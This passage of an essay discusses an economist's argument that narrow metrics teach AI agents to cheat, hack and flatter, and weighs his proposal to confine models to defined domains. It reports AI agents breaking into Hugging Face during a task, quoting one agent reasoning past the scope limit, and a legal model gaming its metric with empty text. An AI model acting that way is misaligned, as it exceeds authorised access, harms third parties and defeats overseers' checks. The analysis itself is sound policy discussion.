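The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, accepts that optimising bad metrics is dangerous but draws a different lesson. He wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing a task. One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. He blames training that relentlessly optimises for user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores, and calls the result "distorted intelligence".

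He suspects that part of the problem comes from adjusting an entire general-purpose model for each new task, so that a bad metric in one area can distort the model's behaviour everywhere, though he considers the models too opaque for anyone to be sure. He proposes confining models to clearly defined domains, such as legal work, and training them on simpler metrics that are harder to game. He also asks whose goals the models should serve, since the interests of AI companies' leaders differ from those of most workers.

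A narrow domain makes it easier to find experts who can check the work and limits how far an error can spread, but it does not make the metric a good one. The hospital score and the model trained on yes-or-no legal questions both had narrow tasks and simple metrics, and both failed. Empty text easily satisfied the legal model's metric, so being hard to game seems the more important of Acemoglu's two requirements for a metric.

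Companies would also need a reason to accept the limits. If general-purpose systems earn more, a firm that confines its models to one domain may lose business to competitors that don't, so the proposal probably needs regulation or liability to enforce it. Narrower models would also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which requires only that each system do one job well enough to replace the person doing it.
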